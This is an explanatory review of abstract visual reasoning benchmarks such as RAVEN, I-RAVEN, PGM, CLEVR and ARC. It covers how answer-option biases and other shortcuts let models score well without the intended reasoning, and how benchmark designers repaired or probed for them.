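# Abstract visual reasoning benchmarks and the shortcuts machines use to solve them

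## What these tests ask and what counts as a shortcut

Abstract visual reasoning is the ability to find and apply a rule that relates simple shapes or scenes, with little need for knowledge of the world. Psychologists have long used puzzles that require it to measure human intelligence, because a solver has to work out the rule rather than recall it. Machine-learning researchers turned these puzzles into benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems with known answers, used to score models. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), in *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, reserve the term for puzzles that consist of shapes alone, and assign written questions about scenes to a neighbouring field, visual question answering. It makes sense to treat the two fields together because models have scored well in both without the reasoning that the designers wanted to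 test.

### Three puzzles

The matrix puzzle comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a 1938 intelligence test. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of pictures with a gap at the bottom right and chooses the missing picture from up to eight options. Suppose the first row holds one, two and three dots, the second row two, three and four, and the third row three dots, four dots and the gap. The count grows by one from left to right, so the answer is the option with five dots. The wrong options are called distractors. Real puzzles often combine several rules. In one that Małkiński and Mańdziuk reproduce, every row has a triangle, a hexagon and a circle as its outer shapes, while the inner shape and its colour stay the same along the row.

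A compositional question comes with a picture and takes several steps to answer. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) introduced a well-known benchmark of this type, with computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. In one question, the solver must give the size of the cylinder to the left of a brown metal object that is to the left of the big sphere. The solver has to find the sphere, the metal object and the cylinder in turn before reporting the size, and a mistake at any step usually makes the answer wrong.

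In a grid transformation puzzle, the solver produces the answer instead of choosing from options. The standard example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, since renamed ARC-AGI-1), which François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The solver works out what changed, then produces the "after" grid for a new "before", with every cell correct. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a task from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC, in which each input grid holds several objects and the output lacks the highest and the lowest. One person who solved it described the rule as removing only the top and bottom objects.

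The intended rule is the one the designers meant a solver to find and use, such as counting the dots, following the chain of objects or deleting the outer two. A shortcut is a regularity that yields correct answers on the benchmark without using the intended rule. Because training rewards correct answers, a network can settle on any feature that produces them, without cheating in the ordinary sense.

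### The horse that could not count

Johnson and colleagues pronounce CLEVR as "clever", in homage to Clever Hans, a horse who drew crowds in Germany in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with his hoof. His owner, a mathematics teacher called Wilhelm von Osten, asked him about sums, dates and musical notes, and Hans mostly answered correctly. A commission investigated in 1904 and correctly found no trickery. Von Osten gave no deliberate signals, and Hans could also perform for some other questioners.

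The psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained Hans's performance in *Clever Hans* in 1907. He ran each task in two versions, one in which the questioner knew the answer and one in which nobody present did. Asked to tap out a number written on a card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner didn't. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated them knowing the answers.

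Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Questioners jerked their heads slightly upward without realising it as the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped at this cue. As far as Pfungst could tell, Hans never looked at the objects he had to count, which will be familiar to anyone who has studied visual question answering.

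Pfungst removed the sight of an informed questioner, which arithmetic does not require, and the score collapsed. A researcher can also do the reverse, removing something the intended rule does require and checking whether the score stays high. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) recommend such checks in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, giving the example of a model that answers questions about a film it has not been shown. Most tests for shortcuts in visual reasoning follow one of these two designs.

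### Where a shortcut can lie

In a multiple-choice puzzle, the options can reveal the answer. Suppose the right answer is a large black triangle, and the designer made three distractors by changing one feature at a time: a small black triangle, a large white triangle and a large black square. Most of the options are large, most are black and most are triangles, so a solver who has never seen the puzzle can find the answer by choosing the most common value of each feature. An answer-only test checks for this shortcut by scoring a model that sees the options but not the puzzle. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated matrix puzzles, had biased options. They also report that the model CoPINet, which solved RAVEN almost perfectly, did much worse on I-RAVEN, a version with repaired options.

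Questions about pictures have a similar weakness in their wording. Johnson and colleagues point out that people tend to ask what covers the ground when there is snow on it, so a model can answer "snow" without looking. When a question's wording correlates with its answer whatever the image shows, the correlation is called a question-conditional bias. Researchers measure it with a blind test, in which they withhold the image and compare the model's score with a baseline. If a question asks for one of eight equally common colours, a blind model should get about 12.5%, and any score well above that comes from the wording.

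Training data can also create a shortcut by leaving out some combinations of features. If every cube in the training scenes is red and every sphere is blue, a model can name the shape from the colour alone, and no single image looks suspicious. Testing the model on a blue cube would expose the shortcut. Such a model lacks compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Neither a blind test nor an answer-only test will detect this, because the model does use the picture but relies on colour instead of shape.

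Researchers usually give ARC grids to language models as text, with a digit for each colour (0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on). The digits are arbitrary labels, but they have an order that the colours lack. On the task with the top and bottom objects, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro received the grids as text and proposed a rule quite different from the human one. Its rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the numerical value of the colour code, and remove the first two. Nobody looking at the coloured picture could have come up with this rule, which fits all the demonstrations but led to a wrong grid on the test item.

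Researchers can check for an encoding shortcut by showing the puzzle as an image to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. An easier way is to change the labels. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with symbols such as & and @ and gave the tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Its score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another.

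### Why an ordinary test set misses them

Researchers normally shuffle their data and set part of it aside for testing. A model that has only memorised its training answers will fail on these new problems. But the same process generated both sets, so a regularity in the training problems also appears in the test problems. Suppose a shortcut gives the same answer as the intended rule on 97% of the puzzles a generator produces. A model that relies on it will score about 97% in both training and testing, and a test set a hundred times larger will only make that estimate more precise.

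Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape. At least three rules would have passed the ordinary test, in which the arrangement stayed the same: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

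The remedy is an out-of-distribution split, in which the test set differs from the training set in a way the designer has chosen. Varying the sizes of the stars and moons would break the pixel-counting shortcut but not the position shortcut, so a good score on such a split rules out only the shortcuts it breaks. Geirhos and colleagues also require that the shifted problems still have a well-defined right answer (white noise has none for a network trained on photographs) and that most current models struggle with them. The last condition is a guide to where to spend effort, since even a split that every model passes is informative about the shortcut it targets.

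### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists describe the gap between Hans's score and his arithmetic as one between performance, the score a solver gets, and competence, the ability that the score is meant to measure. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and stresses that a solver can have either one without the other. A student who copies from a neighbour has performance without competence. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they know things fall but have poor control of their hands.

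Visual puzzles produce both kinds of error. A shortcut inflates the score. A perception error, which is a failure to identify what is in the picture rather than to find or apply the rule, can lower it. Beger and colleagues, for example, found models that stated the intended rule of a grid puzzle but still drew the wrong grid. Chollet adds that a developer with enough training data or built-in knowledge can get a system to almost any level of skill at a given task, and that this skill conceals how well the system would cope with something new. This worry has become more pressing now that models score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1. *PotARCin* (2026) returns to that benchmark to test whether a model that has inferred a task's rule can reuse it in closely related problems.

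Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that an unintended rule is not necessarily a defect. In their view, researchers are quicker to discount a language model's good score than to excuse a bad one. They call the assumption that any strategy unlike the human one must lack generality "mechanistic chauvinism". For example, a model that adds by looking up memorised sums in a giant table is not competent, because it fails on sums outside the table, but a model that has learned a general algorithm is competent even if no human adds that way.

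Geirhos and colleagues would presume the opposite. They advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut explains the result well enough. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they define a shortcut as a rule that works on standard tests and fails on harder ones. They wouldn't call a strange rule that worked everywhere a shortcut either. In the looser usage, any unintended regularity is a shortcut, whether or not it does harm.

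Someone who only wants correct answers objects to a shortcut only because it fails to generalize. A second objection applies when people read the score as evidence of human-like reasoning. Chollet encouraged that reading of ARC by presenting it as a measure of a human-like form of general fluid intelligence. Sorting shapes by colour code would not be evidence of such intelligence, even if it always gave the right answer. Beger and colleagues hold much the same view. They decline to call the unintended rules incorrect, and they accept that non-human reasoning is sometimes desirable, for instance in finding new patterns in protein sequences.

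It can be hard to establish whether a rule generalizes. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over letter puzzles, in which the solver sees one string of letters change and must make the matching change to another. Webb and colleagues found that language models equalled or beat the average person at these and similar analogies. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw the models' scores drop, and concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. GPT-5.2's lower score on the relabelled grids can be explained in the same two ways. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model has overfitted to the usual encoding, because the digits were arbitrary and a solver with the intended rule should not need them. But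 unfamiliar symbols could also cause errors in a model that has the rule. Gemini's use of the order of the colour codes makes overfitting the more likely explanation, though that evidence comes from a different model and benchmark.

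## How matrix puzzles are generated and how answer choices gave the answer away

John Raven designed his matrices in the 1930s for a study of how heredity and environment contribute to intellectual disability. He and his collaborator Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist, had to test large numbers of parents and children at home, at school and at work. According to *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Yang and Kunda, 2023), Raven avoided words because the established intelligence tests took hours, some of the adults could not read, and many workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions.

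The version Raven published in 1938 has 60 puzzles in five sets, and the puzzles get harder within each set and from one set to the next. He wanted them to form a single scale. They all look alike, so someone who fails one will probably fail the harder ones that follow. The smaller puzzles offer six answer choices and the three-by-three puzzles offer eight. AI benchmarks usually copy the larger type, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

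The instructions do not define what it means to complete the grid. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, point out that a solver could in principle find some reason for choosing any of the options, and that the right answer tends to be the one with the simplest justification. In 1990 the psychologists Carpenter, Just and Shell catalogued the rules behind Raven's advanced puzzles. They found five:

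- An attribute stays constant along a row.
- It increases or decreases in steps.
- The figures in two panels add up to the third, or one panel's figures are taken away from another's.
- The same three values appear in every row, in any order.
- Two panels in a row share a value that the third lacks.

### Writing puzzles by program

Sixty puzzles are enough to test a person but far too few to train a neural network. Psychologists had already looked for ways to produce more, because a puzzle loses its value once people have seen it. Yang and Kunda trace the idea to Hornke and Habon, who in 1986 wrote a step-by-step procedure for making matrices and hired university students to follow it by hand. The students chose at random from fixed lists of rules, directions and ways of combining figures, and produced 648 puzzles.

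Barrett and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, did the same by computer and on a much larger scale. Their Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM) dataset contains 1.2 million puzzles for training, 20,000 for validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 200,000 for testing. The program starts each puzzle from an abstract description made up of one to four triples, each naming a relation, a type of object and an attribute. For example, the triple "progression, shape, number" means the number of shapes increases along the rows or columns.

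Each triple combines one of five relations, one of two types of object (shapes or background lines) and one of five attributes (size, type, colour, position or number). Only 29 of the 50 possible triples are usable. Line types, for instance, have no natural order, so they cannot form a progression. Three of the other relations are logical operations. Under OR, the third panel contains everything found in either of the first two; under AND, only what they share; and under XOR, what appears in exactly one of them. The last relation, "consistent union", requires the same three values to appear in every row.

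Once it has the triples, the program picks values that fit them. For the progression in number, it might add one shape at each step along a row. In the easier puzzles, it keeps attributes not covered by any triple the same throughout. In the others, it varies them at random without letting them form a second pattern, and the solver has to work out that they are irrelevant. Barrett and colleagues' best model, the Wild Relation Network, got 78.3% of test puzzles right without this irrelevant variation and 62.6% with it. Finally, the program draws each panel as a small greyscale image.

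Because the program keeps the triples, the designers know each puzzle's rules and could leave chosen rules and values out of training.

### RAVEN

Chi Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN (Relational and Analogical Visual Reasoning) in 2019. It has 70,000 puzzles, 42,000 of them for training. It is much smaller than PGM but has more varied layouts. PGM panels contain shapes scattered over a grid, lines drawn across the whole panel, or both. RAVEN has seven layouts, including a single central shape, two shapes side by side, and a large shape with smaller ones inside it.

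The program describes each panel as a tree. The scene, at the top of the tree, divides into components, such as a left half and a right half, and each component contains objects with their own type, size and colour. The designers took this scheme from a general grammar for images that could have produced new layouts at random, but Yang and Kunda inspected the source code and found that the seven layouts are fixed in advance.

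RAVEN puzzles also combine more rules than PGM puzzles. In PGM an attribute may have no rule, but in RAVEN each component has four rules, one each for the type, size, colour, and either number or position of its objects. Two further attributes, orientation and uniformity, vary as noise. Three of the layouts have one component and four have two, so a puzzle has either four or eight rules. If the layouts are equally common, the average is 44/7, or about 6.29. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) gives the same figure for RAVEN and 1.37 for PGM. RAVEN is simpler in one respect, because its rules run only along rows.

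### Choosing the wrong answers

The program still has to produce seven distractors, which is difficult. Epifania, Brancaccio and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package*, write that distractors should be neither obviously wrong nor irrelevant, so that only someone who has found and applied the rules can reject them. A distractor that breaks every rule is useless because a solver who has noticed any one rule can discard it.

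RAVEN's program makes each distractor by changing a single attribute of the correct answer, much like a method Wang and Su used in 2015. Judged individually, these distractors are excellent. Yang and Kunda explain that each one obeys all the rules but one, so a solver who overlooks a rule is left with several options that look equally good.

The options can give away the answer when the solver looks at all eight together. In the earlier example of the large black triangle, suppose the program makes seven distractors by changing the shape in two, the size in two and the colour in three. "Triangle" and "large" then each appear six times among the options, and "black" appears five times. Every other value appears once. In the table, each option gets one vote for every time one of its values appears in the set.

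| Option | Changed attribute | Shape | Size | Colour | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large black triangle | none | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Large black square | shape | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Large black circle | shape | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Small black triangle | size | 6 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Medium black triangle | size | 6 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Large white triangle | colour | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Large light grey triangle | colour | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
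| Large dark grey triangle | colour | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 |

Counts of six, six and five make the correct answer easy to identify without looking at the puzzle. In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2020) found the same counts in a real RAVEN puzzle whose answer was a black pentagon.

This pattern follows from how the distractors are made. If every distractor differs from the answer in exactly one attribute and no two options are identical, then two distractors that change the same attribute must give it different values. Each wrong value therefore appears only once, while the right value appears at least twice unless all seven distractors change the same attribute. In every other case, the majority vote finds the answer. Adding more distractors of this kind should make guessing harder, but it only makes the majority larger.

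Hu and colleagues also show the flaw with a graph. They draw a dot for each option and join two dots with a line if the options differ in one attribute. The correct answer has a line to all seven distractors. In the example above, the distractors have only two or three lines each, so a solver can find the answer by picking the dot with the most lines.

Psychologists knew about this kind of problem long before RAVEN. White and Zammarelli (1981), in *Convergence principles*, proposed that the options in some common intelligence tests contain information about which of them is correct. They set out three principles for deducing the answer from the options alone, applied them to two tests, and reported an experiment that supported the idea. People also use the options less systematically. According to *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ*, which describes a matrix test for people, test-takers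 sometimes work by elimination and can discard an option that looks unlike all the others. Neural networks get far more practice than people do. A network trains on 42,000 RAVEN puzzles with their answers, so it can learn a pattern that few people taking a 60-item test would notice.

### What models scored without the puzzle

Before releasing PGM, Barrett and colleagues trained a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, on the eight answer options alone. It got 22.4% right, compared with 12.5% for guessing. On puzzles with a single rule, it got 30.1% right when the rule was OR and 15.7% when it was a progression.

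That leak is small, but it matters for the weaker models. A simple convolutional network that saw the whole PGM puzzle scored 33.0%, 20.5 points above chance. The network that saw only the options scored 9.9 points above chance, so nearly half of the simple network's margin was available from the options alone.

RAVEN was released without an answer-only test, but two groups independently ran one in 2020. Benny, Pekar and Wolf (2020), in *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning*, found that a ResNet given only the answer choices got 80.2% of RAVEN right. The same design scored 18.6% on PGM, somewhat less than Barrett and colleagues' version had. Because an answer-only score depends on the network as well as the dataset, a low score doesn't rule out a shortcut that another network might find.

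Hu and colleagues tested a ResNet and CoPINet, the network that had nearly solved RAVEN. They trained each on full puzzles and on the answer choices alone, first with RAVEN and then with I-RAVEN, their version with new answer choices. They also trained their own network, SRAN, on the full puzzles.

| Network and input | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, full puzzle | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| ResNet, options only | 71.9% | 12.2% |
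| CoPINet, full puzzle | 91.4% | 46.1% |
| CoPINet, options only | 94.2% | 14.2% |
| SRAN, full puzzle | 60.7% | 60.8% |

On RAVEN, both networks did better from the answer choices alone than with the full puzzle. CoPINet improved only slightly, but the ResNet gained 18.5 points when the researchers removed the eight panels it was supposed to reason about, presumably because it could then look for patterns only in the options. An answer-only score therefore doesn't measure the share of a model's success that comes from the shortcut, since the ResNet with the full puzzle clearly did not exploit the options as well as it could have.

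The right-hand column provides evidence that CoPINet exploited the answer choices. I-RAVEN has the same grids, rules and correct answers as RAVEN and differs only in its distractors, yet CoPINet's score fell by half, to 46.1%. Hu and colleagues trained it afresh on I-RAVEN, so 46.1% is what the same design could learn to score when a vote among the answer choices no longer revealed the correct one.

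Distractor difficulty could also affect scores, but SRAN's results suggest that it isn't the main explanation. SRAN computes a representation of the rule from the first two rows, tries each option in the third row, and selects the one that best fits the rule. It doesn't compare the options with each other when answering, and its score was nearly the same on both datasets.

An earlier hint of the problem came from Wang, Jamnik and Liò, who avoided a network design that treats the options alike regardless of their order because it seemed to overfit badly on RAVEN. That design should suit matrix puzzles, since shuffling the options does not change which one is correct. Hu and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the dataset, not the design.

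### The repair in I-RAVEN

I-RAVEN is short for Impartial-RAVEN. To build its options, Hu and colleagues choose three attributes of the correct answer and one alternative value for each. Say the answer is again a large black triangle, and the alternatives are square, small and white. The program starts with the answer and adds a copy with a different shape, which gives two options. It then copies both and changes the size of the copies, which gives four. Finally, it copies all four and changes the colour of the copies, which gives eight.

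The resulting eight options cover every combination of shape (triangle or square), size (large or small) and colour (black or white). Each value appears in four options, so every option gets 12 votes and the vote is an eight-way tie. In the graph, every option has exactly three connections, like the corners of a cube. Because a cube can be turned to bring any corner to the place of any other, no method that relies only on how often values recur can single out one option.

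Yang and Kunda describe an earlier generator for human tests, IMak (2018), which built the options for its three-rule puzzles from the same two-by-two-by-two combinations.

A model that sees only the answer choices could still beat chance on I-RAVEN if some values were correct more often than others, for example if black shapes were correct more often than white ones. The answer-only scores suggest that this bias is small. The ResNet's 12.2% is about what guessing would produce. CoPINet's 14.2% is slightly too high to be luck, since random variation on 14,000 test puzzles is about 0.3 points, but the bias is far too small to explain a good score.

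The way the program makes the new options also makes it easier to guess correctly after working out only some of the rules. In the RAVEN example, a solver who has worked out only the shape rule can reject two distractors and must guess among six options. In I-RAVEN, the same solver can reject four and guess among the other four. A solver who has worked out both the shape and size rules has a 25% chance of guessing correctly in the RAVEN example and a 50% chance in I-RAVEN.

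The answer options in I-RAVEN also reveal which rules matter, because they differ in only three attributes. A solver can ignore the rest, even in a puzzle with eight rules. A score on I-RAVEN is therefore evidence that a model has found some of the rules, but only a high score shows that it usually finds all three that the options test.

### The repair in RAVEN-FAIR

Benny and colleagues' program starts with the correct answer as the only option. It then picks an existing option at random, changes one of its attributes to make a new option, and checks that the new option does not also solve the puzzle. It repeats this until there are eight options. A distractor may therefore be one or several changes away from the answer, and the answer is no longer always the option most similar to the others.

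Their answer-only ResNet scored 17.2% on this version, which they named RAVEN-FAIR. They argue that a score slightly above the 12.5% expected by chance is acceptable, because distractors must resemble the answer to be useful. They also say that nobody could identify the correct answer from the graph of options alone.

A short calculation suggests that the option with the most direct links to others is still more likely than the rest to be correct. The correct answer is there from the start, so it has more chances than any distractor to be copied. If the program picks among the existing options with equal probability, the expected number of options made directly from the answer is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/7, or about 2.6. The average distractor has about 1.6 direct links, counting the one to the option it came from. This difference probably accounts for at least part of the 17.2%. Małkiński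 and Mańdziuk note that the same type of network scores 12.5% on I-RAVEN, and they recommend I-RAVEN for this reason.

### Passing the answer-only test is not enough

Choosing the distractors at random is a simple way to stop the options from giving away the answer, but it can make the puzzles easier. Benny and colleagues also tried this, and their answer-only network scored about 13%. A ResNet that saw the puzzle and judged each option separately scored 82.9% when the random distractors came from the same layout as the answer and 94.4% when they came from any layout, compared with 40.4% on the original RAVEN options.

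They illustrate the problem with a history question: when and where did the Declaration of the Rights of Man appear? If the options are August 1789 in France, November 1784 in Italy, December 1780 in Brazil and February 1782 in Japan, someone who knows only that it was French can answer correctly. These options let a solver reach the answer with a fraction of the knowledge, though they don't reveal it on their own. If the wrong options are instead November 1789 in France, August 1784 in France and August 1789 in Italy, the solver must either know all three facts or take a majority vote, choosing the month, year and country that appear most often among the options.

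Distractors that closely resemble the answer test every rule but tend to reveal the answer, while more distant ones hide it but are easy to reject. Benny and colleagues prefer to change the scoring. They show the model the puzzle with one option at a time, have it rate how likely that option is to be correct, and take the highest-rated option. Because the model cannot compare options, even the original RAVEN distractors are safe to use.

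CoPINet's score on RAVEN dropped from 91.4% to 18.4% under this procedure. Benny and colleagues had to remove a module that subtracts what the options have in common, which makes the odd ones out much easier to find. Removing the module may also have damaged the network in other ways. On RAVEN-FAIR, where comparing options helps much less, the same change lowered the score from 50.6% to 36.5%. The score fell by 14 points there and by 73 on RAVEN, which suggests that most of the RAVEN drop came from losing the shortcut. Benny and colleagues' own network, MRNet, scored 84.0% on the original RAVEN while judging each option separately, so a network can solve most of the puzzles without the shortcut.

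Another remedy is to drop the options. *Log File Times as Indicators of Structured Figural Matrix Processing* describes tests in which people draw the missing panel, by hand or by clicking on parts of the empty cell. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives language models text versions of matrix puzzles in which they can write out the missing entry. For its image version, however, it uses 140 multiple-choice puzzles from the RAVEN dataset and shows the model the grid and all eight options in a single picture. A general-purpose model has not necessarily trained on RAVEN, so it may never have learned to pick the option that shares the most features with the others. Running the same 140 puzzles with the grid blanked out would be an easy way to check whether it uses this shortcut.

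## Matrix puzzles that hold back rules and values

Repaired answer options force a solver to use the grid, but the solver may still learn only what the training puzzles look like. Suppose every progression in the training puzzles involves a growing number of shapes. A network could score well on similar puzzles by learning either the general idea of an increase or the appearance of growing groups of shapes. Barrett and colleagues propose testing the network on a different kind of increase, such as shapes that get darker, because only a network that learned the general idea should solve those puzzles.

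PGM is designed to test models on rules and values held back from training, and it comes in eight versions, called regimes. In the neutral regime, the test puzzles are new but come from the same generator settings as the training puzzles. In the other seven, every test puzzle contains something that the training puzzles lack. The validation puzzles always resemble the training puzzles, so the drop from validation to test shows how much the novelty lowers accuracy.

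### What each regime withholds

Colour and size each have ten ordered levels, and two regimes withhold some of these levels from training. In the interpolation regime, the training puzzles use every other level and the test puzzles use the levels in between. In the extrapolation regime, the training puzzles use the lower half of the range and the test puzzles use the upper half. Every puzzle in both regimes has a rule about colour or size, so a solver can't avoid the new values.

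A network that had memorised how particular shades go together should fail at extrapolation, but it might still pass at interpolation by treating each new shade as the nearest one from its training. If it always rounds up, levels 1, 3 and 5 become 2, 4 and 6, which is still a progression. A good interpolation score is therefore fairly weak evidence that a network has learned the rule in a general form.

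Two more regimes withhold combinations of familiar rules. Each rule in PGM is a triple of relation, object and attribute, and 400 pairs of triples can appear together in a puzzle. The held-out triple pairs regime leaves 40 of these pairs out of training. The held-out attribute pairs regime leaves out four of the 20 possible pairs of attributes. For example, a network might train on puzzles with a rule about size and on puzzles with a rule about type, but never on a puzzle with both. Failure on the withheld combinations would suggest that the network had learned whole combinations instead of learning the rules separately.

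The held-out triples regime removes seven of the 29 triples from the training set. A network might train on XOR applied to the colour of lines, and on progressions in the colour of shapes, but never on XOR applied to the colour of shapes. If it fails on puzzles with that last combination, it has probably learned each relation separately for each attribute.

The last two regimes each remove every rule about one attribute from the training puzzles, either the colour of shapes or the type of lines. Failure is harder to interpret in these regimes. In the shape-colour regime, the colour of shapes either stays the same throughout a training puzzle or varies at random. Training therefore rewards a network for ignoring shape colour, but every test puzzle has a rule about it.

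### The original model and its successors

The table gives the scores of Barrett and colleagues' best model, the Wild Relation Network (WReN), and of their network that saw only the answer options. The last column gives the highest test score for each regime among seven later models compared in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025). Guessing would score 12.5%.

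| Regime | WReN, validation | WReN, test | Options only, test | Best later model, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0% | 62.6% | 22.4% | 99.1% |
| Interpolation | 79.0% | 64.4% | 18.4% | 91.6% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7% | 27.2% | 12.7% | 93.7% |
| Held-out triple pairs | 63.9% | 41.9% | 15.0% | 97.7% |
| Held-out triples | 63.4% | 19.0% | 11.6% | 48.8% |
| Held-out line type | 59.5% | 14.4% | 14.4% | 30.1% |
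| Held-out shape colour | 59.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 16.9% |
| Extrapolation | 69.3% | 17.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |

Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing raw scores between regimes, because the puzzles differ in difficulty. Halving the number of colours and sizes, for example, makes the training puzzles easier. Comparing networks within the same regime is safer. In the two held-out attribute regimes, WReN did no better with the whole puzzle than the other network did with the options alone, so it got nothing useful from the grid.

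Barrett and colleagues also trained WReN to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle as well as choose the answer. This raised its score from 27.2% to 51.7% on held-out attribute pairs and from 41.9% to 56.3% on held-out triple pairs. But the score on held-out triples rose only from 19.0% to 20.1%, and the extrapolation score fell slightly. Learning to name the parts of a puzzle helped the network recombine rules it had seen in training but did little for rules or values it had not seen.

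Later models fit the same pattern. DRNet and Małkiński and Mańdziuk's own PoNG both score above 90% on held-out attribute pairs, and PoNG gets 97.7% on held-out triple pairs. The training puzzles evidently contain enough information to learn these rules separately, so WReN's failure was due to the model itself. No model comes close to these scores on held-out triples, held-out attributes or extrapolation.

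An ordinary test would miss these failures, because its puzzles use the same rules and values as the training puzzles. When SCL (the Scattering Compositional Learner), a small network that applies the same module to different parts of its representation, trained with rule labels in the shape-colour regime, it got 98.3% on validation puzzles and 12.6% on test puzzles. In their 2022 survey, Małkiński and Mańdziuk complained that researchers had tested fewer than half of the published methods outside the neutral regime, partly because PGM is so large that training on it eight times, once per regime, takes a lot of computation. MLRN, one of the models they cite, scored 98.0% in the neutral regime and 14.9% at extrapolation.

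The best results at interpolation and extrapolation come from *Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024). Its model splits each panel into objects, compares them with one another, and passes only their positions and the results of the comparisons to the stages that pick the answer. Those stages never receive the objects' actual colours or sizes, which makes these values harder to memorise. Without rule labels, the model scored 91.5% in the neutral regime and 91.6% at interpolation. Its 39.3% at extrapolation is about twice what most rivals manage, but far below its score on familiar values. On held-out shape colour, it scored 14.3%.

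### When the unfamiliar rule is the only rule

The 48.8% on held-out triples may overstate how well the model generalizes. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, point out that these test puzzles can mix withheld rules with familiar ones, so a model can rely on the familiar ones. They built a simpler task in which each row of three panels follows exactly one of 40 rules. The solver sees a sample row and picks which of two other rows follows the same rule.

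They trained networks to classify rows by 35 of the rules, then tested them on the other five. A network's answer was the row whose representation was closer to the sample's. All four networks beat chance, and SCL did best. How well the networks learned a relation in training was a poor guide to whether it would transfer. They learned the arithmetic rules in the training set better than the logical ones, but had particular trouble applying arithmetic rules to new attributes.

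Shang and colleagues also gave 130 of these problems to 25 people recruited online. People were wrong 27.0% of the time and SCL 26.8%, while guessing would be wrong half the time. People and SCL also tended to make more errors on the same pairs of rules (a rank correlation of 0.62 over 13 pairs). The comparison favours SCL in one way, since it was trained on a large set of rows and the people had no training. Recognising that two rows share a rule is also easier than working out what the rule requires in an empty cell. Even so, people clearly make errors on unseen rules too. Barrett and colleagues similarly concede that, while they think anyone who can apply XOR to the colour of lines could apply it to the colour of shapes, the same person might be unsure what XOR of two sizes would mean.

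### Holding back rules in RAVEN

RAVEN had no regimes that held back rules during training, and Małkiński and Mańdziuk added ten in a dataset called A-I-RAVEN. Each regime has 70,000 puzzles, the same number as I-RAVEN. In the A/Color regime, colour stays constant along every row in the training puzzles but follows a different rule, such as a progression, in the test puzzles. Three more regimes do the same for position, size and type. Another three hold back rules for two attributes at once, and the last three each involve colour and one specific rule.

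PoNG, which scores 95.9% on I-RAVEN, had the highest score in all four regimes that withhold one attribute: 80.3% for colour, 79.3% for position, 73.5% for size and 59.4% for type. In the regimes that withhold two attributes, the best scores of any model were 44.7% for colour and size, 34.3% for colour and type, and 33.5% for size and type.

These scores are much higher than the 16.9% on PGM's held-out shape colour, but the answer options probably account for part of the gap. If A-I-RAVEN's options differ in only three attributes, as I-RAVEN's do, a solver that ignores one of them can still be right half the time, and one that ignores two can be right a quarter of the time. The exact baselines depend on how often the withheld attribute is among the three, but 59.4% for type and 33.5% for size and type could come largely from the familiar rules. In the failures Małkiński and Mańdziuk show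 for PoNG with one component removed, the model chose an option that differed from the right answer only in the withheld attribute.

The training puzzles also differ. In PGM's shape-colour regime a network can ignore the colour of shapes, but in A/Color it has to track colour, because an option of the wrong colour breaks the rule that colour stays constant. The A/Color network only has to learn that colour can also change in an orderly way.

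I-RAVEN-Mesh, from the same researchers, draws a grid of one to 12 lines over each puzzle and adds rules for the number and position of the lines. They created it to study whether knowledge transfers from one dataset to another, but in their 2025 experiments they trained and tested on the same kind of puzzle. PoNG scored 89.3% when trained with rule labels. Without them, it scored 32.7%, compared with 79.7% on I-RAVEN. The test puzzles contain no unfamiliar rules, so this gap shows that extra rules alone can make a dataset much harder to learn.

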